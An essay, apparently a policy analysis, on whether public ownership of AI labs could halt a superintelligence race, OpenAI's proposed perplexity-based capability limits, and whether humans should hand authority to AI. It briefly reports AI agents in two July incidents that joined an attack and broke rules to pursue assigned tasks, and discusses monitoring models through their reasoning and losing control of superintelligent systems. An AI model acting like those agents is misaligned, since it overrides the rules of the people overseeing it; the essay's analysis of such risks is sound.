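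A law can forbid a lab from building superintelligence, but the usual definition of superintelligence is too vague for an inspector to decide whether a training run may go ahead. An owner holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to make any decision that laws and contracts leave open, so it can cancel a project simply because it looks dangerous. This is probably the best safety argument for public ownership.

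Ownership can halt the development of superintelligence only if the owner wants to stop. States raced to build nuclear weapons without any profit motive, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI. A public owner might also race, depending on what it stands to gain and lose.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose racing raises a developer's chance of being first by 30 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 5 points. Being first is worth 100. In a disaster, a company can lose no more than it is worth, say 100, while a state that counts the harm to its citizens would lose 1,000. A state that fears a rival also loses 100 in security if the rival is first, so the difference between winning and losing is 200 for that state.

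| Developer | Expected gain from racing | Expected loss from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30 | 5 | Race |
| State that wants only the revenue | 30 | 50 | Hold back |
| State that also fears a rival | 60 | 50 | Race |

Public ownership prevents the race in the second row but not in the third, where the state fears a rival. A verified agreement that stopped the rival would remove that fear and return the state to the second row. The company would still want to race, so the state would have to restrain it by law or take it over.

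### How far AI may exceed people

In late 2026 OpenAI suggested where such an agreement might draw the line. On 22 November Pachocki proposed basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or code. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the actual tokens had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N.

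Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. The second column below assumes OpenAI also uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
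| 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. The investigators learned why the July agents joined the attack by reading the agents' reasoning, so a model whose reasoning nobody could follow would be much harder to investigate.

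On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports their view that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If so, solving alignment would not be enough to keep such a system under human control, whoever owned it.

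Perplexity has weaknesses as a measure of intelligence, and Pachocki admits several. Labs use different test data, and training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. OpenAI also calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

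A limit on perplexity might also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, because the resulting improvements might not count towards the limit. That would be awkward, because the agents in both July incidents broke the rules to pursue their assigned tasks.

None of these problems depends on who owns the labs, and the same limit could apply to a company, a ministry or a joint project of several states. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. OpenAI's plan assumes that several companies will keep competing, which OpenAI says helps prevent a concentration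 of power.

Public ownership could make a limit easier to enforce in the United States, because a government that owned every American lab could order them all to respect it. The government would still need another way to bind Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### Who should make the decisions

People also disagreed about whether humans should keep control even if they can. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this account. Three days before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier in November, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future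 was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he compares rule by AI to autocracy. He argues that even if autocracy made better or faster decisions than democracy, as its defenders have always said, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same goes for government by machines. He distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

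The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports his denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In February he said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would want to "turn it over" to AI, which may refer only to tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give humans orders. That prediction is harder to reconcile with his distinction, though it doesn't show that he wants this to happen.

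The distinction is sound for a single car but less clear for a government. A ministry might let AI assess benefit claims, then draft the rules for those claims, then recommend the budget, with a minister approving each step. Each step is a task, but after enough of them the minister may no longer understand what she is approving. This could happen to a public owner as easily as to a private one, and a public owner's mistakes would carry the authority of the state.

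According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, so it now does much of the engineers' work on its own successors. Amodei says that limits on this may be necessary and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models entirely by itself, but he has not said what the limits should be. A state that owned Anthropic would also have to decide where to set them.

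In September Altman said AI progress could go very badly if people lost the future to AI or if power became concentrated in one person or company. Public ownership is mainly a response to concentrated power, and could make it worse if one government controlled everything. To address the danger of losing control, OpenAI's 2023 essay had suggested that governments could either set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts or agree to limit how fast AI could improve each year. Only the joint project might have changed who owned frontier AI, but OpenAI said the world would also need the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which it called "an open research question".
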